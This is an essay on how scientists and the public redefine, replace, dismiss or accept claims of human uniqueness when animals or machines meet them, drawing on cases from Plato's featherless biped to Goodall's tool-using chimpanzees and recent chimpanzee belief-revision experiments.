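# How societies redraw the line of human distinctiveness when machines cross it

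## Claims of human uniqueness and four ways of answering a counterexample

A uniqueness claim is a claim that all normal humans, and nothing else, have a certain trait. People have long made such claims about reason, language, tools, culture and conscience. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Plato, Aristotle, the Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu and the Islamic philosopher Al-Farabi credited only humans with powers such as abstract reasoning or moral deliberation. The Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi thought the boundaries between species were more fluid, and Darwin denied any fundamental difference between the mental faculties of humans and the higher animals. Since Darwin's day, biologists have found several supposedly unique human traits in other animals, and from about 1950 engineers have built machines that also show some of them, or appear to. Each time, scientists,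 the public and sometimes legislators have had to decide what to do about the claim.

In an early case from Athens, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, to applause. Diogenes the Cynic plucked a fowl, brought it into the lecture room and declared it to be Plato's man, so somebody added "having broad nails" to the definition. The story survives in Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (R. D. Hicks's edition of 1925), written more than five centuries after Plato. Scholars disagree about how far to trust Laertius because he often repeats what he found in his sources, according to Wikipedia's *Diogenes Laertius*. The scene may never have taken place, but it still shows how a definition can be narrowed to exclude a counterexample.

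The claim is that, for every x, x is a normal human if and only if x has the trait T. It has two halves, "all humans" and "only humans", and evidence can refute one without refuting the other. The fowl refutes "only humans". Exact number concepts refute "all humans". Researchers long assumed that every human has them, but cross-cultural studies showed that they depend on tools such as number words, so they are unique to humans but not universal among them. In *Humans have always been unique!*, the primatologist William McGrew (2019) calls a common way of forgetting the "all" half the Space Shuttle Fallacy. Someone asks which animal ever invented algebra or baked a soufflé, and overlooks that hardly any humans have done so either.

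Whether a trait counts as uniquely human also depends on which species are compared. Humans are the only primates that imitate sounds, but seals imitate them too. A difference of degree can also produce a difference in kind. For example, an animal that can hold fewer than four items in memory cannot recognise the pattern ABAB.

Human self-respect has never depended on featherlessness. In an essay for Calcagno and Fuentes's *What Makes Us Human?* (2012), Matt Cartmill and Kaye Brown separate two questions. The first is how to tell a human from other animals, which is an easy empirical matter of upright posture, nimble hands, big brains, short faces and odd hair. The second is which of these peculiarities makes humanity important. That question is not empirical, and people can redraw the boundary whenever they like. Most disputes that follow a counterexample are about the second question, though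 the disputants usually argue as if they were answering the first.

### Four responses

A counterexample to a claim of human uniqueness leaves three statements that cannot all be true: only humans have trait T, this thing has T, and this thing is not human. Logic alone does not settle which one to give up, or whether to change what "T" means. In practice, people respond in one of four ways. In *redefinition*, they keep the trait as distinctively human but tighten what counts as having it. In *replacement*, they give up that trait and name another. In *dismissal*, they reject the finding, or concede the performance but deny that it is evidence of the trait. In *acceptance*, they grant that the non-human has the trait and drop the uniqueness claim.

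Suppose a society holds that humans are the only creatures that draw maps. A naturalist reports crows that scratch lines in wet sand, and other crows that study the lines and fly to food they have never seen. One geographer replies that a real map has a scale, so the crows' lines don't qualify (redefinition). A novelist says that telling stories about where they have been is what has always set people apart, not drawing maps (replacement). A sceptical biologist suspects that the second group of crows followed a smell. Her colleague believes the report but doubts that it shows any grasp of space, and attributes the behaviour to trial and error. Both biologists are dismissing the evidence (dismissal). A schoolteacher tells the class that crows draw maps (acceptance), which doesn't commit the teacher to saying that crows are people.

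One person may combine responses or go through them in turn, and different groups may settle on different ones at the same time. Redefinition and dismissal can also be hard to tell apart in ordinary speech, because "that isn't really a map" can express either. The remark is a redefinition if the speaker has changed the standard, and a dismissal if the speaker keeps the old standard and denies that the crows met it. Louis Leakey set out similar options in his reply to Jane Goodall's report of tool-making chimpanzees.

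Mathematicians face the same choice in a more exact form. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) staged a classroom argument over Euler's conjecture that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube fits the conjecture (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a solid shaped like a picture frame with mitred corners does not (16 − 32 + 16 = 0). One pupil calls for surrender, which means scrapping the conjecture and starting again. The opposite reply, which Lakatos called monster-barring, is to deny that the frame was ever a polyhedron. Downing (2019) describes monster-barring as strategically redefining the concepts so that the counterexample no longer applies.

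### Repair and evasion

Monster-barring sounds disreputable, and yet the narrower concept that came out of the Euler dispute was a good one. The solids that obey the formula are those with the topology of a sphere, and that, as *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) observes, is a class worth marking off. Compare the chemists who held that burning substances give off phlogiston. Metals gain weight when they burn, so some defenders proposed that phlogiston weighs less than nothing. Barnes, in *The paradox of predictivism*, uses phlogiston theory to illustrate the ad hoc hypothesis, which a defender adds only to shield a theory from refutation. Both the geometers and the chemists changed something after the bad news came in. The phrase "moving the goalposts", meaning to change a criterion after something has met it, fits both and so cannot tell them apart. Three tests do better:

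1. Did people state the new criterion before anything met the old one?
2. Is there a reason for the new criterion independent of the case it excludes?
3. Could anything satisfy it?

The easiest thing to check is when a criterion was proposed. As the philosopher John Worrall remarks, a scientist cannot tailor an assumption to a result she does not yet know about, and a geographer who wrote ten years ago that maps need a scale was not thinking about crows. Predictivism is the related view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone fitted the theory to it afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) surveys a large literature on whether that is true. Worrall thinks the date itself does not matter. Astronomers had long known that planets seem to halt and run backwards, but this still supported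 Copernicus's theory, because the effect follows directly from watching other planets from a moving one. So a criterion can still be good if it was proposed after the counterexample. An earlier one may be worth little, since in a large field somebody will have proposed almost anything in advance, so the people now invoking the criterion must be the ones who already held it.

The second test therefore matters more when a requirement is added late. A scale lets a traveller work out unmeasured distances, which would be a reason to care about scales even if no crow had ever drawn in the sand. But a napkin sketch showing a guest the way to the station has no scale either. Cameron Buckner's *Morgan’s Canon, Meet Hume’s Dictum* (2013) offers a way to weigh such considerations. Rival definitions of a psychological term trade off scope (how many cases the term covers) against power (how much it tells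 us about them). A definition that separates humans cleanly from animals gains power, but it loses most of its scope if it applies only rarely even to humans.

The third test identifies criteria that are no longer about the trait. If a map is by definition a drawing made by a person, no crow can produce one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, find the same fault in any definition of a mental ability that includes facts about its physical implementation, because a system running on silicon then fails by definition, whatever experiments show. Words like "real" and "genuine" can have the same effect less obviously. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls them honorifics whose standards a critic can reset at will, and cites critics of neural networks for whom "real" learning requires the ability to give a demonstration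 from formal definitions, a standard that would also exclude children learning to walk.

A person may still choose a definition that only humans can meet and say so, as in "By folk song I mean a song that people made." But it is misleading to present the result as a discovery about the world. Cartmill criticized his own field for this in *Human uniqueness and theoretical content in paleoanthropology* (1990). He argued that large brains, language and upright walking were uniquely human by definition, and that scientists had put much ingenuity into redefining them whenever findings about animals threatened that uniqueness. He also described a drawback that defenders of uniqueness seldom consider. General laws explain things by grouping them with similar cases, so they cannot explain a trait defined to have no similar cases.

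### Errors in both directions

Dismissing a counterexample leaves the criterion unchanged, so it needs a different kind of scrutiny, and sometimes it is justified. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance, what a system does on a task, from competence, what it is capable of under ideal conditions. In their examples, a student who cheats can pass an exam without knowing the subject, and a program that looks up sums in a giant table of memorised answers cannot add. Another student knows the subject but fails from nerves, so observers who judge competence by performance can underestimate it as well as overestimate it.

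Anthropomorphism is the error of crediting a non-human with human traits it lacks. Comparative psychologists have guarded against it for over a century with Morgan's Canon, C. Lloyd Morgan's rule against explaining an action by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it adequately. In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (1997) named the opposite error anthropodenial, the refusal, in advance, to credit animals with human-like traits. His main example was Binti Jua, a gorilla at Chicago's Brookfield Zoo who picked up a three-year-old boy after he fell into her enclosure, cradled him and carried him to a door. Some scientists suggested that this might have been confused maternal instinct, since people had raised her and taught her parental skills with a stuffed animal. De Waal asked why nobody looks for such explanations when a man who is fond of dogs rescues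 one from the road.

The question about the double standard is fair, but it doesn't settle what the gorilla's motives were. In *Assessing Frans de Waal’s Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, a review of a later book, Smits objected that de Waal had replaced one dogma with another by treating the mental continuity of humans and animals as a fact to illustrate rather than a hypothesis to test. The charge fits the 1997 essay less well, since de Waal there recommends using the resemblance to frame predictions, for instance about deception among chimpanzees, and then testing them. His positive argument is that when two closely related species behave alike, similar mental processes probably lie behind the behaviour. Because it depends on kinship, this argument covers fewer cases than his term is now applied to. A computer program is not biologically related to humans, so crediting it with a human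 trait requires a different argument.

Buckner's concept of *anthropofabulation* applies to both animals and machines. It means combining a human-centred definition of an ability with an exaggerated picture of how well humans perform it. His case study is the dispute over whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the capacity to represent what others see, want or believe. Both camps agree on much of the behaviour. Chimpanzees have some success in responding to what a rival can see when they compete for food, but they mostly fail in cooperative tasks. The sceptics, chiefly Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli, reserve the term for an ability to reason about mental states across very different situations. Yet Povinelli has also conceded that people do not rely on that ability most of the time in everyday interactions. The sceptics therefore hold chimpanzees to a standard at the top of the human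 range, well above how humans usually perform. Buckner proposes a corrective he calls "Hume's Dictum", after a passage in David Hume, which says that we should apply to humans whatever explanation or suspicion we apply to animals.

He argues that anthropofabulation leads people to a verdict on too little evidence, not that the verdict is always false. Some traits may be unique to humans, and he thinks that recursive grammar probably is, among animals.

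The bias leads researchers to design unfair experiments. Researchers have compared the scores of children tested on a caregiver's lap with those of chimpanzees tested with strangers behind Plexiglas. Humans also beat language models, the programs behind chatbots, in a test of sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, but the researchers had given the humans instructions, training and feedback without giving the models any of these. Millière and Rathkopf report that when Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better.

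### Ability, consciousness and standing

There are three separate questions about a machine: what it can do, whether it is conscious (that is, whether there is something it is like to be that machine), and what people owe it or should let it decide. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. For example, people rely on calculators without owing them anything, and they owe infants a great deal while letting them decide very little.

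A long tradition in ethics ties claims of human uniqueness to claims of higher moral status. In *The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism* (2020), Carrie Figdor defines humanism as the view that every human has a higher moral status than any non-human, and notes that its defenders usually base it on uniquely superior human cognition. For anyone who holds that view, a clever animal is a moral problem, and by extension so is a clever machine. Figdor argues that the justification is circular, because a difference between evolved capacities cannot make one life worth more than another unless someone has already assumed that it does. Humanists will dispute this, but whoever is right, it is useful to distinguish, as Figdor does following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, between appraisal respect, which is earned by merit and comes in degrees, and recognition respect, which is owed equally to all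 persons. Genius earns appraisal respect without adding to recognition respect, just as an eagle's eyesight does not make its life worth more than a person's. A machine could likewise win admiration for its proofs without acquiring a moral claim on anyone. If it could suffer, though, many philosophers would grant it some claim however badly it reasoned.

Most of the historical record concerns how people reacted to the abilities of animals and machines. People often bring up consciousness and moral standing mid-argument, responding to a report of what an animal or machine did by questioning what it feels.

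### Reference classes and base rates

To forecast the response to the next counterexample, we can start by counting responses to earlier ones. A reference class is a set of comparable past cases, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred among them. Suppose twenty restaurants have opened on a street and twelve closed within three years. The base rate of closure is 60 percent, a reasonable first guess for the twenty-first. Suppose also that experienced owners ran five of the twenty, and only one of those five closed. If the new restaurant has an experienced owner, the narrower class gives a base rate of 20 percent, but that rate is based on only five cases, and arithmetic alone can't determine which class to use.

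Uniqueness claims raise the same difficulty, since a chimpanzee that makes a tool and a computer that proves a theorem may belong in one class or in two. How cases get onto the list matters just as much. Writers still repeat the story of Plato's fowl because somebody changed the definition. If the audience had simply accepted the counterexample, there would have been no anecdote to pass down. Quiet acceptances tend to go unrecorded, so a base rate of redefinition taken from famous cases will probably be too high.

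## Bones, tools and culture: animal findings from the 1780s to today

Eighteenth-century anatomists looked for the difference between humans and animals in the skeleton, and some thought it lay in the upper jaw. Most mammals have an intermaxillary bone, which holds the upper front teeth. Petrus Camper in the Netherlands and Johann Friedrich Blumenbach in Göttingen held that apes have this bone and humans lack it. In March 1784 the poet Johann Wolfgang von Goethe, who was comparing skulls at Jena with the anatomist Justus Christian Loder, found traces of the bone's seams in human skulls. The bone forms in the human embryo but fuses with neighbouring bones so early that an adult's face shows no join. The French anatomist Félix Vicq d'Azyr had already noticed similar seams, though Goethe did not know this.

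Camper read Goethe's manuscript and agreed with him about the walrus, but still denied that humans have the intermaxillary bone. Loder included the bone in an anatomy textbook in 1788, four years after Goethe's manuscript, while Blumenbach took a good deal longer to accept it. Camper was right about how an adult skull looks from the front, but a seam in a young skull is good evidence against his claim that humans never have the bone. Goethe drew a wider conclusion in a 1784 letter, writing that no single detail of the body would distinguish humans from animals.

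In 1857 Richard Owen, Britain's leading anatomist, put humans in a mammalian subclass of their own because of three brain features he thought only they had: a rear lobe that extends back over the cerebellum, a horn of the fluid-filled cavity inside that lobe, and a ridge in the horn called the hippocampus minor. Thomas Henry Huxley contradicted him in public at Oxford in June 1860, and over the next two years Huxley and his allies dissected the brains of apes and monkeys and found the same parts. In 1866 Owen conceded that apes have them, but said they were modified and poorly developed, and he kept the subclass.

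Owen's retreat was a redefinition, and it does badly on the three tests (whether anyone stated the new criterion beforehand, whether it has a reason of its own, and whether anything could meet it). He introduced the grade of development only after dissections had contradicted his claim, and he never said how developed an ape's ridge would have to be. He had a better argument in brain size, because a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Huxley, who won the dispute, also thought humans were distinctive. In *Man's Place in Nature* (1863) he wrote of a vast gulf between civilised people and animals, and named speech as the distinctively human endowment.

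### How scientists came to deny animal minds

Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ in degree had precedents. Rollin (2007), in *Animal Mind*, places him in a line of British thinkers who took animal thought for granted. Locke thought animals could reason about particular things but could not abstract, and Hume thought it ridiculous to deny that they think. Darwin added experiments. He gave earthworms paper triangles and leaves, some from plants that grew thousands of miles away, and recorded which end they pulled into their burrows first. He concluded that worms have a rudimentary notion of shape and can learn from experience. But he described a beaver as senseless when it drags logs about where there is no water to dam.

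Darwin and his contemporaries also readily accepted that apes use tools, as the magazine Asterisk notes in an essay on the history of animal cognition. In 1875 Colonel A. Lane Fox, president of the Anthropological Institute, granted that apes throw sticks and stones and crack nuts with hammers. He drew the line at making tools and choosing special forms for special uses. The Jane Goodall Institute's *How Jane Changed Science Forever* (2026) reprints his speech, in which he called the idea of man as a tool-making animal "clear, defined, and unassailable". According to Oakley (1957), in *Tools Makyth Man*, Benjamin Franklin seems to have been the first to use the phrase, a century earlier. Unlike Owen's criterion, this was one that apes could meet, and some did 85 years later.

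By then many scientists doubted that apes used tools at all, although Lane Fox had treated it as generally accepted. The reversal began because some of the evidence for animal intelligence was unreliable. Darwin had given George Romanes forty years of notes on the subject, and Romanes's *Animal Intelligence* (1882) included stories of scorpions that attempted suicide and foxes that took revenge after a failed hunt. Morgan's Canon of 1894 was a remedy for such stories, under which scientists were to explain behavior by lower mental faculties rather than higher ones where they could.

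In Berlin in 1904, crowds watched a horse named Clever Hans appear to add, subtract and tell the time by tapping a hoof. His owner believed the ability was real. But when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, the horse failed. Hans had been watching the questioner's face and posture, which changed slightly when he reached the right number of taps. This was a striking skill, but the skeptics were right that he wasn't doing arithmetic.

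Behaviourism went much further. In 1913 the American psychologist John B. Watson urged his colleagues to drop all reference to consciousness and study only observable stimuli and responses. He wanted to do without consciousness in people too, so he was not defending human uniqueness. He accused those who traced the evolution of consciousness of measuring everything against the human mind. B. F. Skinner, his most famous successor, wrote in 1938 that, apart from complexity, he expected rats and humans to differ only in verbal behaviour. Outside the laboratory, however, people still credited one another with minds, so the practical effect was to deny minds only to animals.

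Rollin argues that psychologists gave up the belief in animal minds because their values changed, not for the usual reasons that facts had refuted it or someone had exposed a flaw in its logic. The belief had been both coherent and fruitful in the work of Darwin and Romanes. But psychologists wanted a science as respectable as physics, Watson promised the public a technology for improving children and criminals, and the period favoured simplicity in music, architecture and philosophy. Later textbooks presented behaviourism as the natural result of Morgan's Canon, but Rollin went back to Morgan's work and found that Morgan took animal consciousness for granted and even believed that everything in nature has a mental side.

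Rollin also shows how long the denial lasted. At a conference in 1982, a pain researcher said that dogs do not really feel pain as humans do, because the activity in their cortex is different. Rollin asked whether he experimented on dogs and applied the results to people. When the researcher said he did, Rollin replied that either his speech or his life's work must be false.

Rollin was an advocate who had helped to draft American legislation on laboratory animals. His argument is stronger against the textbooks than against the behaviourists' original worry, which the Clever Hans case supported. The case showed that honest and experienced observers could be badly wrong about animals' minds, which was a reason to distrust anecdotes like Romanes's. It did not show that animals have no minds, and it was no reason to rule the question out, since Pfungst had found out what the horse was doing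 by testing it.

### Man the tool-maker

Students of human evolution needed a definition of "human" to decide which fossils qualified. Kenneth Oakley of the British Museum (Natural History) published *Man the Tool-Maker* in 1949, and in *The Earliest Tool-makers* (1956) he judged "the tool-making animal" the most satisfactory definition of man from a scientific point of view, ahead of the talking animal and the religious animal. A great advantage of this definition was that tools survive in the ground. Jane Goodall remembered hearing it from her schooldays onwards, according to the Jane Goodall Institute's *How a Woman Changed the Definition of Man*.

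Goodall arrived at the Gombe Stream reserve, in what is now Tanzania, on 14 July 1960. She was 26 and had no degree. Louis Leakey, the palaeoanthropologist who sent her, hoped that studying wild chimpanzees would help explain early humans, and he thought her lack of training was an advantage. For two months she saw very little because the animals fled when she came within 500 yards. According to *How Jane Goodall Changed the Way We See Animals* (Pruitt, 2025), in October she watched through binoculars as an older male she called David Greybeard sat on a mound, pushed a grass stem into a hole, pulled it out and picked something off it with his mouth. After he left, she tried it herself and found termites clinging to the stem. Her notebook for 6 November describes a clearer view of two males at a termite hill, one of them holding the straw in his left hand and taking the insects off with his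 lips.

Goodall (1963), in *Jane Goodall’s original tale of chimpanzees still astonishes today*, described how chimpanzees fish for termites. Before the termites fly, they extend their tunnels to the surface and seal them with a thin layer of soil. The chimpanzee scrapes the seal away, puts in a stem, waits for the termites to bite it and gently pulls them out. It may do this for two hours. When the end of the stem bends, the chimpanzee breaks the bent piece off, and if it has picked a leafy twig, it strips the leaves before using it, which Goodall called the "first crude beginnings of tool making". She had also seen chimpanzees carry a twig up to half a mile, from one termite hill to the next, when none was ready for fishing.

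Leakey's reply to her news is famous, but its exact wording is unreliable. The quotation site Quotewise reproduces Goodall's recollection of a telegram: "Now we must redefine tool, redefine Man, or accept chimpanzees as humans." Pruitt puts "man" before "tool" and has Goodall, not Leakey, sending the telegram. The version in Asterisk, "we should by definition have to accept the chimpanzee as Man", goes back to Goodall's book *In the Shadow of Man* (1971), where she paraphrases Leakey. The telegram text comes from a 1998 recollection, and her 1963 article omits his reply, so the 1971 paraphrase is the earliest of these versions to appear in print.

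The longer version is still logically sound, since each of Leakey's options gives up one of the three statements that a counterexample brings into conflict. Nobody took the last option. Some of Goodall's critics dismissed her work as sentimental, and she later recalled a "violent scientific and theological uproar", but Oakley accepted the finding in print within nine years.

By 1960, specialists had known for decades that captive chimpanzees could make tools, contrary to popular accounts in which nobody suspected it. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had watched them do it, and Oakley had said so in 1951. But Köhler had not seen an ape shape an object for later use with no reward in sight. In *Man the Skilled Tool-maker* (1969), Oakley acknowledged that the Gombe chimpanzees had done this, since they prepared stems before they could see a termite nest. He still thought scientists should keep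 toolmaking as a criterion for being human. He argued that evolution has no hard-and-fast lines, that tools are paramount in human life and rare in that of apes, and that chimpanzees were at most "incipient tool-makers".

Foresight was a fair criterion because Köhler had raised it long before Gombe, there are good reasons to care about it, and the chimpanzees showed that an animal could meet it. Oakley's move in 1969 is harder to judge. He turned to the frequency and importance of tool-making only after chimpanzees had met the foresight criterion, but he had an independent reason to keep a criterion based on tools, because speech doesn't fossilize and casts of the inside of a skull did not reliably reveal it. His criterion has the same weakness as Owen's, since he didn't say how much tool-making would be enough.

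The encyclopedia entry *Animal Tools* interprets Oakley more narrowly, as meaning that only humans make tools of flaked stone. A stem used to fish for termites is much simpler than a hand axe, but so are the earliest stone tools. In 1989 Thomas Wynn and William McGrew compared chimpanzees with the makers of Oldowan tools, the simple flakes and cores of early Africa, looking at manufacture, carrying distances, spatial thinking and ways of learning. According to *"An ape's view of the oldowan" revisited*, by Wynn, Hernandez-Aguilar and colleagues, the two men concluded that everything archaeologists had reconstructed about those early toolmakers would fit within the range of apes. Researchers later found that wild capuchin monkeys produce stone flakes by accident when they pound rocks together. Cosmos' *Stone ‘tools’ may not have been made by human ancestors, research finds* (2017) concluded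 from this that archaeologists must "set the bar higher" and look for some artefact that is quintessentially human.

That is a redefinition after the event, and Cosmos openly presented it as one. The change is still reasonable if the question is who made a given flake. Whatever anyone believes about human dignity, a flake that a monkey can produce unintentionally is poor evidence of a human ancestor, and cut marks on nearby bones would strengthen that evidence. Lane Fox also required that an animal choose special forms for special uses. Chimpanzees have now met that requirement too, 150 years later. The University of Oxford's *The Engineer Chimpanzees* (2025) reports that those at Gombe deliberately pick plants that make more flexible termite tools.

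Some of the delay in such cases comes from poorly designed tests. Gibbons, small apes of Southeast Asia, had a reputation for not using tools because they ignored the ones that experimenters laid on the ground in front of them. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are much better suited to swinging from branches than to picking things up from a flat surface. When experimenters hung the tools from a branch instead, the gibbons used them readily. Elephants failed to recognise themselves in mirrors that were too small for them. Better experiments corrected these underestimates, as they had corrected the overestimate of Clever Hans, whose examiners had unknowingly let him use a cue.

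### From culture to open-ended culture

Goodall's 1963 article contained a second challenge, which drew less public attention. She thought young chimpanzees learned termite fishing by watching and imitating others, so she called it "a crude and primitive culture". Other scientists severely criticised her use of the word "culture", according to the Jane Goodall Institute.

The critics could have used a standard that the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber set out in 1928. Thinking about Köhler's apes, he listed what it would take to call their behaviour cultural. Somebody must invent a new pattern, others must learn it from the inventor, it must take a consistent form, it must persist after the inventor has gone, and it must spread between groups and down the generations. In 1978 McGrew and Caroline Tutin added two conditions, that the behaviour should go beyond subsistence and occur without human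 interference. Their example was a grooming posture in which two chimpanzees clasp hands overhead. It was common at Kasoje, in the Mahale Mountains, and absent at Gombe, less than 200 kilometres away. McGrew's thesis, *Chimpanzee material culture*, compares the two populations and includes a section on the additional conditions.

In 1999 Andrew Whiten and eight colleagues, including Goodall and Tutin, who had worked with McGrew, pooled the records of the long-term field sites. They found 39 patterns of tool use, grooming and courtship that were customary or habitual in some chimpanzee communities but absent in others, where the environment could not explain the difference. It then became common to speak of chimpanzee cultures, some 36 years after Goodall had done so. Kroeber's list easily passes all three tests, because it was old, it described what anthropologists cared about in human customs,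 and an animal could satisfy it.

Sceptics had meanwhile asked for more. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and others argued that human traditions depend on faithful imitation and teaching, whereas a chimpanzee may see only that termites come out of a mound and then work out its own technique. *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*, a study from the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, supports their view. Tomasello connected imitation with cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps the improvements of the last and adds its own, producing things no one could invent from scratch, such as bicycles and legal codes. The sceptics made this demand after the chimpanzee findings, so it fails the test of timing. But there is a strong independent reason for it, since accumulation would help to explain why humans live in the Arctic and chimpanzees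 don't.

Animals could meet this demand too, at least modestly. In a 2017 experiment, Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro released homing pigeons in pairs and kept replacing the more experienced bird with a novice. Over successive "generations", the routes became more direct than those of birds that flew alone or with a fixed partner. This kind of accumulation is very limited, since no route can be shorter than a straight line.

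Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman gave up the cumulative criterion in a 2024 paper, *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*. They compared human culture with animal traditions and with other forms of inheritance outside the genes. A young leafcutter ant queen, for example, takes some of her colony's fungus when she leaves to found a new colony, and over millions of years the farmed fungus has changed along with the ants. Morgan and Feldman concluded that neither accumulation nor faithful copying is unique to humans. They think human culture is distinctive in its scope. Animal traditions can vary only within limits, while people can keep adding new kinds of thing, perhaps because they can hold in mind long plans made up of smaller ones.

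This is replacement, as the paper's title says. The authors' reason for it does not depend on any particular animal, because they want to explain the ecological success of humans and tried seven candidate explanations before settling on this one. The third test is more difficult. A finite record can show that one tradition has produced more kinds of thing than another, but not that a tradition has no limit. Unless someone says how much variety would count as open-ended, a defender could always describe the next animal tradition as nearly open-ended.

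### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Rationality is among the oldest claims to human uniqueness, and its most recent test comes from Ngamba Island. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, published in *Science* in October 2025, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues asked whether chimpanzees update a belief in proportion to the evidence. Animals follow evidence all the time, but changing one's mind when, and only when, better evidence arrives is a stricter requirement, which philosophers have often treated as a mark of human reason.

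The team ran five experiments, each with 15 to 23 chimpanzees, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. In the first two, an experimenter hid food in one of two boxes and gave a clue that pointed to one of them. The chimpanzee chose a box, received a clue that pointed to the other, and chose again. Sometimes the weaker clue came first and sometimes the stronger. In one version, the strong clue was a view of the food through glass and the weak clue was a rattle from a shaken box. In another, which Krywko (2025) describes in *The evolution of rationality*, the rattle was the strong clue and a few crumbs beside the box were the weak one. A chimpanzee that always trusted its eyes over its ears would have followed the weaker clue in that version.

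The animals switched far more often when their first clue had been the weak one. A summary by the researchers, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), gives the statistics for 15 chimpanzees: χ² = 14.03 in the first experiment and 20.52 in the second, each with one degree of freedom. If order made no difference, results that lopsided would turn up less than once in a thousand tries. Jan Engelmann, one of the team, told Krywko that the chimpanzees followed the evidence in about 80 percent of cases, and that about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern. (The numbers of animals vary a little between accounts.)

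Engelmann thinks many other species would pass those two experiments, but the later ones were harder. In the third, the chimpanzees had three boxes, one with strong evidence of food, one with weak evidence and one with none. When the experimenter removed the first, most chose the second, so they had kept track of the weaker evidence too. In the fourth, they apparently distinguished new evidence from repeated evidence. Shaking the same box again did little to change their minds, while a new kind of clue, such as the sound of a second piece of food dropping in, did much more.

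The fifth experiment used what philosophers call an undermining defeater, which is information that takes away your reason for a belief without giving you a reason to believe anything else. In some trials, a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then pulled out a stone. In others, it chose a box because it had seen an apple through blurry glass, and the experimenter revealed that the apple was a picture. In the control conditions, the experimenter revealed something that left the evidence intact, either a leaf or a clear screen. Twenty-two chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often after a defeater than in the controls (χ² = 16.27), with no detectable difference between visual and auditory evidence. Engelmann said nobody on the team had really expected them to manage it.

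An earlier study supports the idea that chimpanzees keep some track of their own uncertainty. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose between two cups, then offered them a smaller but certain reward in place of their choice. The chimpanzees took the certain reward more often when they had not seen where the food went.

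Outside scientists mostly accepted the result at once. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Brian Hare of Duke University said the chimpanzees had "knocked it out of the park". Christopher Krupenye of Johns Hopkins agreed that chimpanzees reflect in some way, but left open what reflection is in an animal without language.

The researchers proposed a replacement themselves, as Huxley had. Engelmann suggested that humans have a further "social rationality", in which people comment on one another's thinking and so improve it. Hanna Schleihauf described what makes humans special by saying, "We give and ask for reasons." This passes the first test, because well before the research at Ngamba, philosophers had described reasoning in those terms and some cognitive scientists had argued that it evolved for argument. The ability also matters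 whether or not it sets humans apart, because a species that can pool its reasons can correct mistakes that no individual would notice.

The team has already begun to test the new line with a further experiment, in which a chimpanzee made a choice and then watched a competitor choose the opposite box. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had any evidence, though it could not always see the evidence itself. The 22 chimpanzees deferred more often when the competitor had good evidence and they had none than when the reverse was true. The effect was much weaker than in the earlier experiments (z = 2.02, p = .043), and deferring to a better-informed rival is not the same as asking for its reasons. But chimpanzees may share one part of social rationality with humans, the ability to judge whether someone else is worth following.

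### The scientific case for a gap

Although earlier claims of human uniqueness had failed, Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli defended a new one in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They granted that animals learn, categorise, use tools and respond to many kinds of relations they can perceive, but argued that only humans reinterpret what they perceive in terms of abstract roles and relations between relations. A child, for example, can see that a kennel is to a dog as a nest is to a bird, although kennels don't look like nests. Penn and his colleagues thought this capacity underlies human analogy, causal explanation and the understanding of other minds, and that its absence would explain why animals fall short in all three.

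Their treatment of "same" and "different" illustrates the argument. Pigeons and baboons can learn to sort screens of sixteen identical icons from screens of sixteen different ones, which looks like a grasp of sameness. But they do worse on the "different" screens when experimenters reduce the number of icons, whereas most people treat two unlike icons as just as different as sixteen. Two different icons contain little variety, so these errors suggest that the animals were responding to the amount of variety on the screen, a simpler process that would also explain their successes.

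This argument is more careful than Owen's or Oakley's. It concerns a specific capacity, rests on reasons that don't depend on findings about any one animal, and includes a description of the kind of performance that would prove it wrong. Smits's objection that de Waal took mental continuity as a fact to illustrate belongs on the same side. Common descent guarantees that human abilities grew out of earlier ones, but not that each exists in a lesser form in some living animal, just as the ancestry of bats doesn't guarantee that some living animal can partly fly.

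Critics replied in the same issue of the journal. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected that the hypothesis redescribes the difference between humans and animals without explaining it. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton pointed to their work on scrub-jays. Jays that had stolen another bird's food would later move their own food if a rival had watched them hide it, while jays that had never stolen mostly did not. Emery and Clayton thought the simplest explanation was that the thieves imagined what the onlooker might do. Penn and his colleagues preferred to explain the behavior by what the birds had learned about competitors and caches, without any idea of another mind. Buckner's complaint about inflated human standards applies here too.

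The belief-revision study bears on this dispute because a defeater is evidence about evidence, which looks like a relation between relations. A defender of the gap can reply that a chimpanzee that sees a stone come out of the box may lower its estimate that the box holds food without thinking about why it had believed in the food before. The leaf and the clear screen rule out the idea that any surprise would have the same effect, but they don't rule out this explanation. The dismissal is honest because it keeps the old criterion and offers a testable rival explanation.

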